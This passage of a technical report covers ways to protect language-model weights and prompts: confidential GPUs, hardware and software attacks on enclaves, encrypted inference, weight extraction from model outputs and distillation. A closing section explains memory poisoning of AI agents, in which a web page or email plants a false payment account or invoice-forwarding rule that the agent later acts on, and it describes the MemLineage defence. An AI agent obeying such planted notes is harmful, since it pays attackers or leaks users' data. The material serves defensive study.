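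5. The loader sends the reports and the encrypted data key to the key service. The service checks the signatures and compares the measurement with a list of approved ones. If everything matches, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the loader's public key and returns it. The shops must trust the operator of the service and anyone who can edit the list.
6. The loader decrypts the weights inside protected memory and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link. The shops must trust the loader not to leak them and the GPU maker to keep other programs out.

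The untrusted server relays all messages between the loader and the key service, but it cannot substitute its own public key because the hardware has signed the loader's key as part of the report. Other ways of tying a report to a connection are less reliable. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of attested TLS, which adds attestation to the usual encrypted internet connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that all seven methods the researchers tested let an attacker divert a connection to a compromised machine, which the client would still accept as genuine. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

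A measurement identifies a program without showing what it does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want everyone involved to be able to read the loader's source code. They also recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program. The shops could then compile the loader themselves and compare its measurement with the one in the report. If only the cloud provider built the loader, the shops could not rule out a hidden function that copies the weights.

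The GPU is harder to check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's confidential mode, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. On servers with several B300 GPUs, the cloud provider also controls the switches that connect them. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that customers cannot yet verify the software that configures those switches.

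### Where the key service runs

The easiest choice is the cloud provider's own key service, which may already support attestation. But the provider could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. A thief who takes over the shops' administrator account could also decrypt them, by finding the encrypted files in storage and editing the rule that controls who may use the key.

The shops could instead run the service on their own machine. That removes the cloud provider from step 5, but they would have to protect the master key themselves and write software to check attestation reports. A mistake in that software could release the key to a false loader.

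The service can also run inside a TEE, where it generates the master key and never releases it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this is effectively necessary for the top two of the five security levels in a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, which cover theft by capable states. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so on those the service would have to run continuously to keep the key in memory. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

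### What the labs have built

Anthropic's version differs from the full design because not all accelerators support confidential computing. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, the loader runs in a separate virtual machine and looks to the rest of the system like an accelerator. It accepts only programs signed by a build server that ensures several engineers have reviewed the code. A security chip called a trusted platform module measures the software as it starts.

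This version does not yet have encrypted memory that the processor can share with the accelerator. Anthropic therefore relies on its compute providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines. The full design was meant to avoid having to trust the provider. Anthropic described the work as early and did not commit to a product.

Companies have since deployed confidential inference mainly to protect users' prompts. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists Apple, Google and Meta as running such systems and gives a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch one by mid-2027. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a similar product that hides prompts and answers from the infrastructure operator. OpenAI has advertised for a hardware security architect to align new hardware with its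 "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements" (*Hardware Platform Security Architect*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly confirmed that it protects its most capable models' weights this way in production.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a stricter alternative, with purpose-built facilities, fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. These restrictions make it impractical for general use, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

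### How much slower a protected GPU is

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have offered a confidential mode since the H100. It hardly slows the calculations themselves. Yin and Wang multiplied matrices on a B300 in this mode at 99.8% of normal speed. A hardware firewall protects the GPU's memory, so the GPU doesn't have to spend time decrypting each number it reads.

The slowdown comes from communication between the processor and the GPU. The GPU cannot read the processor's protected memory directly, so software has to encrypt data and place it in a shared buffer for the GPU to decrypt. Commands to the GPU also travel over an encrypted channel. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that each command took 15.7 microseconds on a B200 with this protection and 3.5 without it. In a test of a 9-billion-parameter model, the processor sent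 about 185 commands for each step of text generation, so the slower commands added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5.

Yin and Wang traced almost the entire slowdown on their B300 to small copies from the processor to the GPU, which took 44 times as long as usual. They ruled out command overhead as the main cause. The serving software has an option meant to overlap copies with calculations, but in confidential mode the copies have to wait for one another. Turning that option off recovered 57% of the lost speed.

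Results on H100s also varied. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports losses of 4 to 8%, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) measured larger losses at Mozilla. The wait for the first word grew by 22% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 28% for a 30-billion-parameter one. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested a server that kept swapping three models in and out of one GPU.

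The table shows each loss as a percentage of the normal speed. Wang and colleagues report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed in confidential mode.

| Study | GPU | Model and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 7B, 10 requests per second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 30B, 5 requests per second | 17% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Three models of 7B to 8B, swapped | 31 to 41% |
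| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 8B, standard software, 16 requests at once | 34% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 8B, standard software, 64 at once | 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 120B, 16 at once | 2.8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 120B, 64 at once | 1.7% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 72B, adapted software, up to 32 at once | under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | 229B, adapted software, 32 at once | about 3% |
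| Yin and Wang | B300 | 27B, standard software | 13 to 26% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 120B, light load | 1% |

Model size does not explain these differences. The 120B model on the B200 lost less than the 8B model because the larger model's design prevents copies from running during calculations, so confidential mode had no overlap to remove. A faster GPU can increase the relative loss because calculations take less time while the delay at the boundary stays the same. With the same software, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on a B300.

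Larger batches spread the fixed overhead of each step over more requests. But when a model runs on several GPUs, confidential mode also encrypts the traffic between them, which grows with the batch. With the 229B model, Asad and Grunseid found no measurable performance loss at up to 8 simultaneous requests and a 5.4% loss at 64. The percentage loss is smaller for long answers because the GPUs exchange most data while reading the prompt. It fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to 1.1% for 2,048.

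Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala. Both companies have a commercial interest in confidential computing. Most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs. Their explanations are useful for tuning a system, but a company that has not done that tuning should not plan on a loss of only 1%. Wang and colleagues recommend reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity at first, which is safer for the shops.

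### Decrypting a large checkpoint

One processor core can decrypt about 13.9 GB of AES-256-GCM data per second, according to Asad and Grunseid. At that rate, the shops' 400 GB model would take about 29 seconds to decrypt on one core, or just under 2 seconds on 16 cores if the work divides evenly. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights is 2 TB and would take about 144 seconds on one core or 9 seconds on 16.

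The loader then has to encrypt the weights again to send them to the GPUs. Each GPU receives about 10 GB per second, so eight GPUs taking 50 GB each would need 5 seconds, compared with 1 second without protection. One passage in Asad and Grunseid's paper gives a rate of only 3.5 GB per second, at which the transfer would take 14 seconds. Reading the files from disk takes almost a minute, so it remains the slowest step in either case.

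Unsuitable loading software can add far more time than the encryption does. With a common default loader, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 63 GB model onto a B300 in confidential mode. At that rate, the shops' model would take half an hour. Preparing several encrypted channels in advance and using them in parallel cut the time to 8.4 seconds. Both measurements used confidential mode, so the difference is due to the loader rather than the encryption.

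Loading time matters most to operators that often switch models. In the swapping experiment by Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, the server answered about 50% of requests within 40 seconds in confidential mode and 70% without it. The shops use one model all day, so they could leave it on the GPUs.

### Steps that still use RSA or elliptic curves

AES-256 can protect the stored weights and data key, so the weak point is when the key service encrypts the data key for the loader. Amazon's key service, for example, has used RSA for this step. An attacker who steals the encrypted weights and records the key-release message could decrypt both once a quantum computer can break RSA. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include such "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks among their risks. Sending the message over a connection with post-quantum key exchange would prevent such an attack if the connection ends inside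 the TEE and not on the untrusted server.

Intel, AMD and Nvidia also use elliptic curves to sign their attestation reports. Intel uses ECDSA, as CyberInsider explains, and AMD's certificate chain also contains RSA. As with other signatures, recording them now does not help a forger, so the manufacturers have more time to replace them. They may need that time because the signing keys derive from secrets built into each chip, and a server bought today may still be running after 2030.

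Intel plans to add post-quantum cryptography to its confidential-computing technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel will also phase out SGX, its older TEE technology, in favour of TDX, which protects whole virtual machines.

### Attacks on the hardware

An attacker with access to the server may not need a quantum computer. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, disclosed in October 2025, that uses a device placed between a memory module and its slot to observe the encrypted traffic. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a setup. According to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes and the attacker must also control the operating system.

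The attack works because these servers encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. The researchers used this to recover an attestation key from an Intel server with all security updates. With that key, they could sign false reports for software running without any protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer.

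The damage therefore extends beyond the server under attack. If the shops' key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker might be able to obtain the shops' weights with a key stolen from a single processor anywhere. Chuang and colleagues recommend verifying that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting only specific processors known to be in one.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed another attack in September. The researchers' device makes the memory discard new data, so the processor continues with old data that still decrypts correctly. The attack works against protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD servers, and on Intel it also lets the attacker forge attestation reports. The attacker needs control of the server as well as the device, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential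 Computing* (2026).

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail by saying that their products are not meant to withstand such physical attacks. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), left its earlier position unchanged, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the memory encryption of existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that guarded data centres are harder to attack this way, because someone has to install the device. Anyone relying on this protection would still have to trust the data centre's staff.

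Other attacks need only software. *Mior* (2026) shows how a malicious hypervisor can read and change protected memory on AMD servers or forge their reports. *SKYFALL* extracts protected data through an AMD processor's cache. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) recovers the secret from which AMD's Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. These attacks matter more for a well-guarded data centre because an intruder who takes over the host remotely could carry them out.

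### Ways around the encryption

An employee who can edit the list of approved measurements can approve a loader that copies the weights. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* recommends that nobody have permanent access to critical systems and that employees ask a colleague for temporary access. An attacker would then have to deceive or recruit a second person. The key service could apply the same principle by requiring two approvals for every change to the list.

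Flaws in approved software are harder to control, because attestation confirms that the right program is running even if that program has a bug. The loader must process files and network messages that pass through the untrusted server. If a malformed file lets an attacker run code inside the TEE, the attacker can read the weights while the attestation report remains valid. After fixing such a flaw, the shops must remove the old version from the approved list, or an attacker could start it, obtain the key and exploit the flaw again. They must also refuse keys to a loader in debug mode, because that mode lets the server inspect the loader's memory.

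Anthropic is considering a limit on how much data can leave servers that hold decrypted weights. At 1 MB per second, copying the shops' model would take more than four and a half days, giving the shops time to notice. A limit would not stop someone from training an imitation on the model's answers, which are much smaller than the weights.

Intruders may also find valuable data outside the weights. A company's business systems hold salary records, customer details and internal messages, often in software from other firms. Encrypting the weights does not protect this data, and the messages could help an attacker identify the employees who control access to the keys.

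## Running a model while its weights or inputs stay encrypted

A confidential GPU can run a model at close to normal speed, but its user has to trust the chip maker and the people guarding the data centre. Three techniques rely on mathematics instead. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read. Secure multiparty computation splits the data among several servers so that no single one can read it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. Researchers have applied all three to language models with seven or eight billion weights, but the models run thousands of times slower than normal.

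Suppose the hearing-aid shops want to ask a larger model about a customer's notes, and an outside company runs that model on its own servers. Homomorphic encryption would hide the notes from the company.

### Adding and multiplying encrypted numbers

The toy lattice scheme with arithmetic modulo 23 already allows addition of encrypted values. Earlier, the pair (17, 21) with the value 8 encrypted a 1, with a total error of 2. The first line of the public key, (2, 7) with 19, encrypts a 0 with an error of 1. Anyone can add the two ciphertexts position by position, which gives (19, 5) with 4. The holder of the secret (3, 5) computes 3·19 + 5·5 = 82, which is 13 modulo 23. Subtracting 13 from 4 gives −9, or 14 modulo 23, which rounds to 11, the value that represents 1. The sum is correct, but the error has grown to 3, and rounding fails once the error exceeds 5.

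Language models compute with fractions, so most homomorphic systems for them use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic. One ciphertext typically holds 32,768 numbers, and the server adds or multiplies all of them at once. CKKS stores each number as a scaled integer. With a scale of 1,000, for example, 1.5 becomes 1,500 and 2 becomes 2,000. Their product is 3,000,000, and the server divides it by 1,000 to return to the original scale.

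Each such division also shrinks the modulus, the number that plays the role of 23 in the toy scheme. After a fixed number of multiplications in a row, the modulus is too small for another. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) uses settings that allow 13 multiplications in a row.

An operation called bootstrapping restores the modulus. The client gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the server uses it to run the decryption steps without seeing the result. This produces a new ciphertext that encrypts nearly the same numbers and has room for more multiplications. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, measured 0.37 seconds for one bootstrap on an H100, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. They point out that the method assumes it is safe to publish a key encrypted under itself. CKKS relies on the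 same family of lattice problems as ML-KEM, so better attacks on lattices could affect it too.

### Replacing softmax with polynomials

Additions and multiplications are enough for the large matrix products in a model, but not for functions such as softmax. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. CKKS can't compute exponentials or divide directly, so developers replace such functions with polynomials.

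A polynomial can approximate a function well over a limited range of inputs. Fan, Chen and colleagues explain in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) that a wider range or a smaller permitted error requires a polynomial of higher degree, which takes more multiplications. Language models are hard to approximate this way because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest.

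Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, reduced the range from about 2,400 to 6 without retraining the model. They put a few fixed tokens in front of every prompt to absorb the most extreme values. They also rotated the model's internal coordinates to spread large values over many positions, and adjusted the weights so that the model's output stayed the same.

To compute softmax on encrypted data, one method first divides the scores by four so that a degree-15 polynomial can approximate the exponential. It then reverses the division in two rounds. Each round squares the softmax outputs and rescales them to add up to 1, which has the same effect as doubling the scores. For example, outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, then 0.69 and 0.31 after rescaling.

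The approximation can be badly wrong if an unusual prompt produces a value outside the expected range. The server cannot detect this because the value is encrypted. Fan and colleagues widen the measured ranges by a factor of 1.2 to make out-of-range values less likely, but they can still occur.

### A seven-billion-weight model on encrypted prompts

Park and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards. The prompt can have up to 4,096 tokens, but only the last 128 are encrypted. This suits the shops if they can send a long fitting manual unencrypted and encrypt only a short note about the customer. Processing the prompt takes 85 seconds. Each further token takes 33 seconds, so generating 100 tokens would take another 55 minutes. The 85-second and 33-second figures are the measured time for one of the model's 32 layers multiplied by 32, and they exclude choosing the next token.

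To estimate the loss of accuracy, Park and colleagues simulated the errors on unencrypted data and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With errors of about 2⁻¹², perplexity stayed at 5.49 for Llama-2-7B and 6.13 for Llama-3-8B. With errors eight times larger, Llama-3-8B's perplexity rose to 6.33. Fan and colleagues found that their polynomials raised perplexity slightly, from 12.67 to 12.79, but they tested only 1,016 tokens. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a relative error of 0.035% in the model's final internal values during an actual encrypted run of Llama-3-8B.

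Speeds are improving quickly. THOR, a 2025 system, took 602 seconds for one pass through BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, on an A100. You et al. ran the same method in 24.6 seconds on one A100 with better software. For the prompt step of Llama-3-8B, *Cerium* reported 43 seconds in December 2025. Eleven months later, You et al. reached 25.3 seconds on eight H100s, or 94.5 seconds on one, for 128 encrypted tokens.

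Most of these systems leave the choice of the next token to the client. The server returns an encrypted score for every token in the vocabulary. The client decrypts the scores, picks a token, encrypts it and sends it back, so it has to stay online throughout. Kanpak and Unat's system chooses each token under encryption, so the client can disconnect until the answer is complete. With GPT-2 small, which has only about 124 million weights, the system took 4,630 seconds on an H100 to process the prompt and then 544 seconds per token. Letting the client choose the tokens saved only 2.2% of the server's time in their tests.

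Encryption also makes the data much larger. With Yu and colleagues' settings, a ciphertext of 32,768 numbers takes up to 9.6 MB. A prompt of 128 tokens, about half a kilobyte of text, fills 16 ciphertexts for Llama-3-8B, or roughly 150 MB. The client must also send evaluation keys for operations such as bootstrapping. With You and colleagues' bootstrapping settings, each key is about 115 MB and a model needs dozens, but the client sends them only once.

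The server's operator learns only the lengths of the prompt and answer, not their contents. All these systems keep the weights unencrypted on the server, so they would not protect the shops' own model on a rented machine. The shops could in principle encrypt the weights too, but at up to 293 bytes per number, their 400 GB model would grow to as much as 59 TB. Computation would also be slower, because multiplying two ciphertexts takes longer than multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number.

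Researchers disagree about whether the weights are safe from the client. Yu and colleagues list protecting the weights from the client as a goal of their system, while Fan and colleagues explicitly exclude it. The client never receives the weights, but the errors in a returned ciphertext can depend on them, and the server must add further noise to hide this dependence.

The security analysis also assumes that the server follows the protocol and only tries to learn what it can. A dishonest server could run a cheaper model, and the client could not tell. The client must also avoid sending decrypted numbers back to the server, because they contain traces of the encryption errors, from which the server could calculate the secret key.

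*SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 homomorphic systems. Only a fifth of the implementations ran an unmodified model with the entire prompt encrypted. Most of the authors work for Duality Technologies, which sells privacy technology based on homomorphic encryption, yet they conclude that it remains impractical for many applications in which a person waits for the answer.

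### Splitting numbers between servers

Secure multiparty computation hides a number by splitting it into random-looking shares. Suppose a customer has a hearing loss of 40 decibels at one pitch and 55 at another, and a tiny model multiplies these by the weights 2 and 3 and adds the results. The correct answer is 80 + 165 = 245. With all arithmetic modulo 1,000, the calculation works as follows:

1. The shops choose two random numbers, 712 and 130, and send them to server A.
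2. They send server B what is missing from the true values: 328, because 712 + 328 = 1,040, and 925, because 130 + 925 = 1,055.
3. Server A calculates 2·712 + 3·130 = 1,814 and keeps the remainder, 814.
4. Server B calculates 2·328 + 3·925 = 3,431 and keeps 431.
5. The shops add the two results and get 1,245, which leaves 245.

Each server's shares, taken alone, are just random numbers. Even a quantum computer could not recover the hearing loss from one server's shares, because they are equally consistent with every possible value.

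The servers needed no communication because both knew the weights. If the weights are also secret, the shops can share them in the same way, but then the servers have to multiply two shared numbers. They can do this with a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers and their product, such as 17, 9 and 153. Each server holds a share of each number but knows none of the three.

To multiply the hearing loss 40 by the weight 2, the servers jointly reveal two differences, 40 − 17 = 23 and 2 − 9 = −7. These reveal nothing about 40 or 2 because 17 and 9 are random and secret. The product equals 23·(−7) + 23·9 + (−7)·17 + 153 = 80. The servers know 23 and −7, so they can compute shares of this sum from their shares of 9, 17 and 153.

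Every multiplication of new secret numbers needs a new triple and an exchange of messages. The servers can prepare triples in advance with slower cryptography or get them from a trusted dealer. For a matrix product, they can reveal the masked weights once and afterwards exchange only masked inputs. Each server would then send about 6 MB per token for Llama-2-7B's weight matrices, at 8 bytes per number.

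Functions such as softmax add far more traffic because they involve comparisons, exponentials and divisions. Newer systems such as *FuseFSS* (2026) reduce this traffic with function secret sharing, which splits a function into two keys, one for each server. Each server applies its key to the same masked input, and the two results add up to the value of the function. The servers have to prepare these keys in advance too.

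PUMA, a three-server protocol first posted in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, is a useful benchmark. It needed about 200 seconds to generate one token with LLaMA-7B, according to *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025), which lists 832 seconds for BumbleBee, a two-party protocol. PUMA's servers exchanged about 1.8 GB for that token, with a prompt of only eight tokens. Researchers test many other systems on much smaller models. *SecMoE* (2026) names BERT and GPT-2 as the usual choices. It also notes that SHAFT, a leading 2025 system, relies on a trusted dealer.

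Secret sharing appeals to the shops because it can hide both the customer's notes and the weights from the companies that own the servers. But PUMA is secure only if its servers follow the protocol and no two of them pool their data. If two cloud companies each hold one of a model's two shares, they can reconstruct all the weights by adding the shares, and so can an intruder who breaks into both companies.

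### Proving which weights produced an answer

Someone who pays for a large model may want evidence that the provider used it. The provider could share the weights and let the customer repeat the calculation, but would then lose control of them. Zero-knowledge proofs let the provider give this evidence without revealing the weights.

The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. Under the definition in *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), the customer knows the commitment, the model's architecture, the prompt and the answer, and a later proof shows that there are weights that match the commitment and produce that answer from that prompt.

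Such proofs can be short because a random check can replace a long calculation. Suppose the tiny model has a second row of weights, 1 and 4, next to 2 and 3. For the inputs 40 and 55, the outputs are 245 and 260. A checker picks random numbers, say 5 and 7, and combines the outputs into 5·245 + 7·260 = 3,045. Combining the rows of weights in the same way gives 17 and 43, and 17·40 + 43·55 is also 3,045. If the provider had claimed 246 instead of 245, the combined outputs would have been 3,050, which does not match.

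If the random numbers come from a large enough range, a false answer almost never passes. The provider must commit to the answer before learning the random numbers. Further cryptography lets the provider prove the match without revealing combinations such as 17 and 43. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer of a model and links the proofs, so that the output of one layer must be the input of the next.

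*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388.3 seconds to generate a 183 kB proof for Llama-2-7B and 2.36 seconds to check it. The paper also presents a much faster method, which commits to all intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, opens those along one path through the network, and takes 12 milliseconds to check. However, this method only spot-checks the computation, and its 3.4 MB proof reveals the weights along that path.

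*FlashProve-Next* (2026) keeps the weights hidden however many proofs the provider makes. It also avoids processing the unused parts of models that use only some of their parts for each token. But the provider has to store about 32 bytes of encoded data per weight. The shops' 400 GB model has 200 billion weights at 2 bytes each, so its encoded data would take up about 6.4 TB.

A proof of inference hides the weights from the customer, but the provider still sees the prompt, the answer and the weights. If the shops rent a server to run their own model, the server still needs the unencrypted weights to make the proof. A proof also does not show that the committed weights are any good, so the customer still needs a signature or a test result that connects the commitment to a model worth paying for.

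NanoZK's commitments rely on elliptic curves, so an attacker with a powerful enough quantum computer could forge a proof. As with signatures, a customer who checks a proof before such computers exist is not at risk from this attack.

### Time and data compared

For comparison, an ordinary H100 reads all 16 GB of Llama-3-8B's weights for each token it generates, which takes about 0.005 seconds at 3.35 TB per second. The homomorphic data sizes in the table are calculated from Yu and colleagues' settings and exclude the evaluation keys.

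| System | Model and hardware | Time | Data sent | Loss of accuracy | What it hides, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | Llama-3-8B, one H100 | about 0.005 s per token | the text itself | none | Nothing from the server's operator |
| Park and colleagues, homomorphic | Llama-2-7B, eight RTX 4090s | 85 s for the prompt, 33 s per token | about 150 MB for the prompt | none in simulation | Encrypted part of the prompt and the answer, from a server that follows the protocol |
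| Yu and colleagues, homomorphic | Llama-3-8B, one A100 | 97 s per token | about 10 MB per new token | none in tests of the approximations | Prompt and answer, from a server that follows the protocol |
| PUMA, multiparty | LLaMA-7B, three CPU servers | 200 s per token | 1.8 GB | little | Prompt and weights, from each server if no two cooperate |
| zkLLM, zero-knowledge | Llama-2-7B, GPU | 388 s per proof | 183 kB | small, from rounding | Weights, from the customer; also stops a provider from cheating |

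The 97 seconds reported by Yu and colleagues is about 12,000 times as long as an A100 would need without encryption. Al Badawi and colleagues similarly put the gap at roughly four orders of magnitude. The homomorphic systems in the table would therefore suit a short, very sensitive query that can wait, but not an agent advising a customer in the shop.

### Recovering weights from a model's answers

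Even perfect encryption leaves a model's answers readable to the person who asked, and those answers contain information about the weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed that a model's answers can reveal an entire layer.

The last layer of a language model multiplies an internal list of numbers by a matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had three tokens, the list had one number, and the matrix were the column (2, 1, −3). One prompt might produce the scores (4, 2, −6) and another (10, 5, −15). An attacker who saw the scores would notice that every set is a multiple of the same column, and would therefore know the last layer except for a constant factor.

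OpenAI's Ada model computed scores for about 50,000 tokens from an internal list of only 1,024 numbers, so every set of scores was a combination of the same 1,024 columns in its last layer. The researchers collected the scores for more than 1,024 prompts and used singular value decomposition, a standard method, to count the independent directions and recover the layer's roughly 51 million numbers, up to an unknown change of coordinates. The attack did not reveal the earlier layers.

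OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to any token's score. By raising different tokens into the visible list, the researchers could work out the hidden scores one group at a time. They extracted the last layers of Ada and of Babbage, which has an internal width of 2,048, for less than $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they determined the width and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost less than $2,000.

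OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers reported the attack. OpenAI stopped users from combining the bias with log-probabilities in this way, which makes the attack more expensive, but the paper also describes slower variants that need no log-probabilities.

Homomorphic encryption can make this attack easier. When the client chooses the tokens, it decrypts the complete list of scores at every step, so it doesn't need the bias trick. Llama-3-8B has an internal width of 4,096, so a client would need about 4,100 lists. At Yu and colleagues' speed, it could collect them in less than five days, although the small errors in CKKS would make the result less exact. A provider with secret weights could prevent this by choosing the tokens under encryption, as Kanpak and Unat do.

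An attacker can also copy a model's abilities without recovering any weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, and companies often do this with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and described similar campaigns against GPT, Gemini and Grok.

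OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published the same month, describes operators who got models to reproduce in their answers the internal reasoning that OpenAI withholds from users. The operators did not need to break any encryption to do this.

Providers respond by looking for suspicious use. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data such campaigns collect by around 90 to 99%. Encrypting prompts would make this kind of monitoring harder. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges each, which may not look unusual for a busy customer. A provider can search for similar requests across accounts if it can read the prompts, but otherwise it can only examine payment details, network addresses and the number and timing of requests.

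## Signed agent memory in MemLineage and rival designs

Memory poisoning puts harmful content into an agent's memory through the pages, emails and tool results that the agent ordinarily reads. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) studies agents such as OpenClaw and Claude Code on the assumption that the attacker can only publish text where the agent may come across it, and cannot query the agent, see its output or reach the user's machine.

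### How a web page becomes an instruction

Suppose the shops' agent looks up news about hearing-aid suppliers and opens a page that an attacker wrote. Among several true items, the page mentions that the manufacturer now takes payment at account 4471. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides such an attack into three stages, and the attack fails if any one of them does:

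1. Writing: the memory software keeps the attacker's point when it processes the page. It may shorten or reword the text, so the stored note need not match the original.
2. Retrieval: in a later session, a request about an invoice brings up the note.
3. Use: the agent acts on the note and pays the attacker.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) describe an email that falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store this claim as a preference and forward every later invoice. Yang and colleagues tested five open-source memory systems on 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and chat tasks, and attacks succeeded against all five. Rewriting the harmful text to suit a particular memory system increased attack success by about 2% to 31%. They also observed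 poisoned notes spreading. When an agent acts on a poisoned note and records what it did, the record can become a second copy, so deleting the original may not end the attack.

Three older attacks differ in how they get harmful content into an agent's memory. AgentPoison plants entries that the agent retrieves when a query contains a chosen trigger phrase. MINJA uses only ordinary queries, which lead the agent to write the harmful entries itself. MemoryGraft plants false records of past successes, which the agent retrieves when it meets a similar task. According to figures cited in *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), AgentPoison succeeded 62% of the time with one poisoned entry among 23,000, and MINJA got its entries stored in about 98% of attempts.

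### What MemLineage records about each note

MemLineage is a software library that signs every memory entry and tracks where its content came from. Ouyang and Hou described it in *Memlineage* (May 2026) and built it for LangGraph, a common agent framework. Each entry contains the text, the writer, a time, a random number, a hash of the source data and a hash of the model's context at the time of writing. It also has a trust level and a list of parent entries. The writer signs all of this with Ed25519, an elliptic-curve signature scheme.

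The user, the agent and each approved tool have their own key pairs, and a registry on the host computer lists the public keys. When the agent retrieves an entry, the library checks the signature and discards the entry if the check fails. The trust level is part of the signed data, so an intruder who can edit the database cannot relabel a web page as the user's own words.

A Merkle log contains a hash of each entry's identifier and signature. To delete an entry, the host adds a deletion marker to the log and leaves the old hash in place, so nobody can remove an entry from the record unnoticed. But a deleted entry still has a valid signature and log proof, so the retrieval software must also check for the marker. Otherwise, an attacker could put the deleted entry back.

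The parent lists form a graph of which entries influenced which. Every link has a weight between 0 and 1, and the library can set it in three ways:

- It gives every entry that the agent had just retrieved a weight of 1.
- It asks a second language model how much each retrieved entry influenced the new one.
- It reads the attention values inside the model, which requires open weights. Ouyang and Hou have left the tests of this method for later.

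Trust levels run from 0 for the user's own statements to 3 for outside content such as web pages. Level 1 is for notes derived from trusted entries and level 2 for notes derived from untrusted ones. A new note c takes the worst level among the parents p whose link weight w exceeds a threshold τ:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

For example, a note might have a user statement (level 0, weight 0.9) and a web page (level 3, weight 0.5) as parents. The note gets level 3 with a threshold of 0.3, but level 0 with a threshold of 0.6, because the web page no longer counts. A higher threshold therefore makes the system less strict.

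Ouyang and Hou prove that if a chain starts from an untrusted entry and the weight of every link exceeds the threshold, the last note is also untrusted. The proof goes link by link, showing that each note is at least as untrusted as its parent. The theorem covers only the recorded graph and does not guarantee that the graph contains every real influence or that the weights are right.

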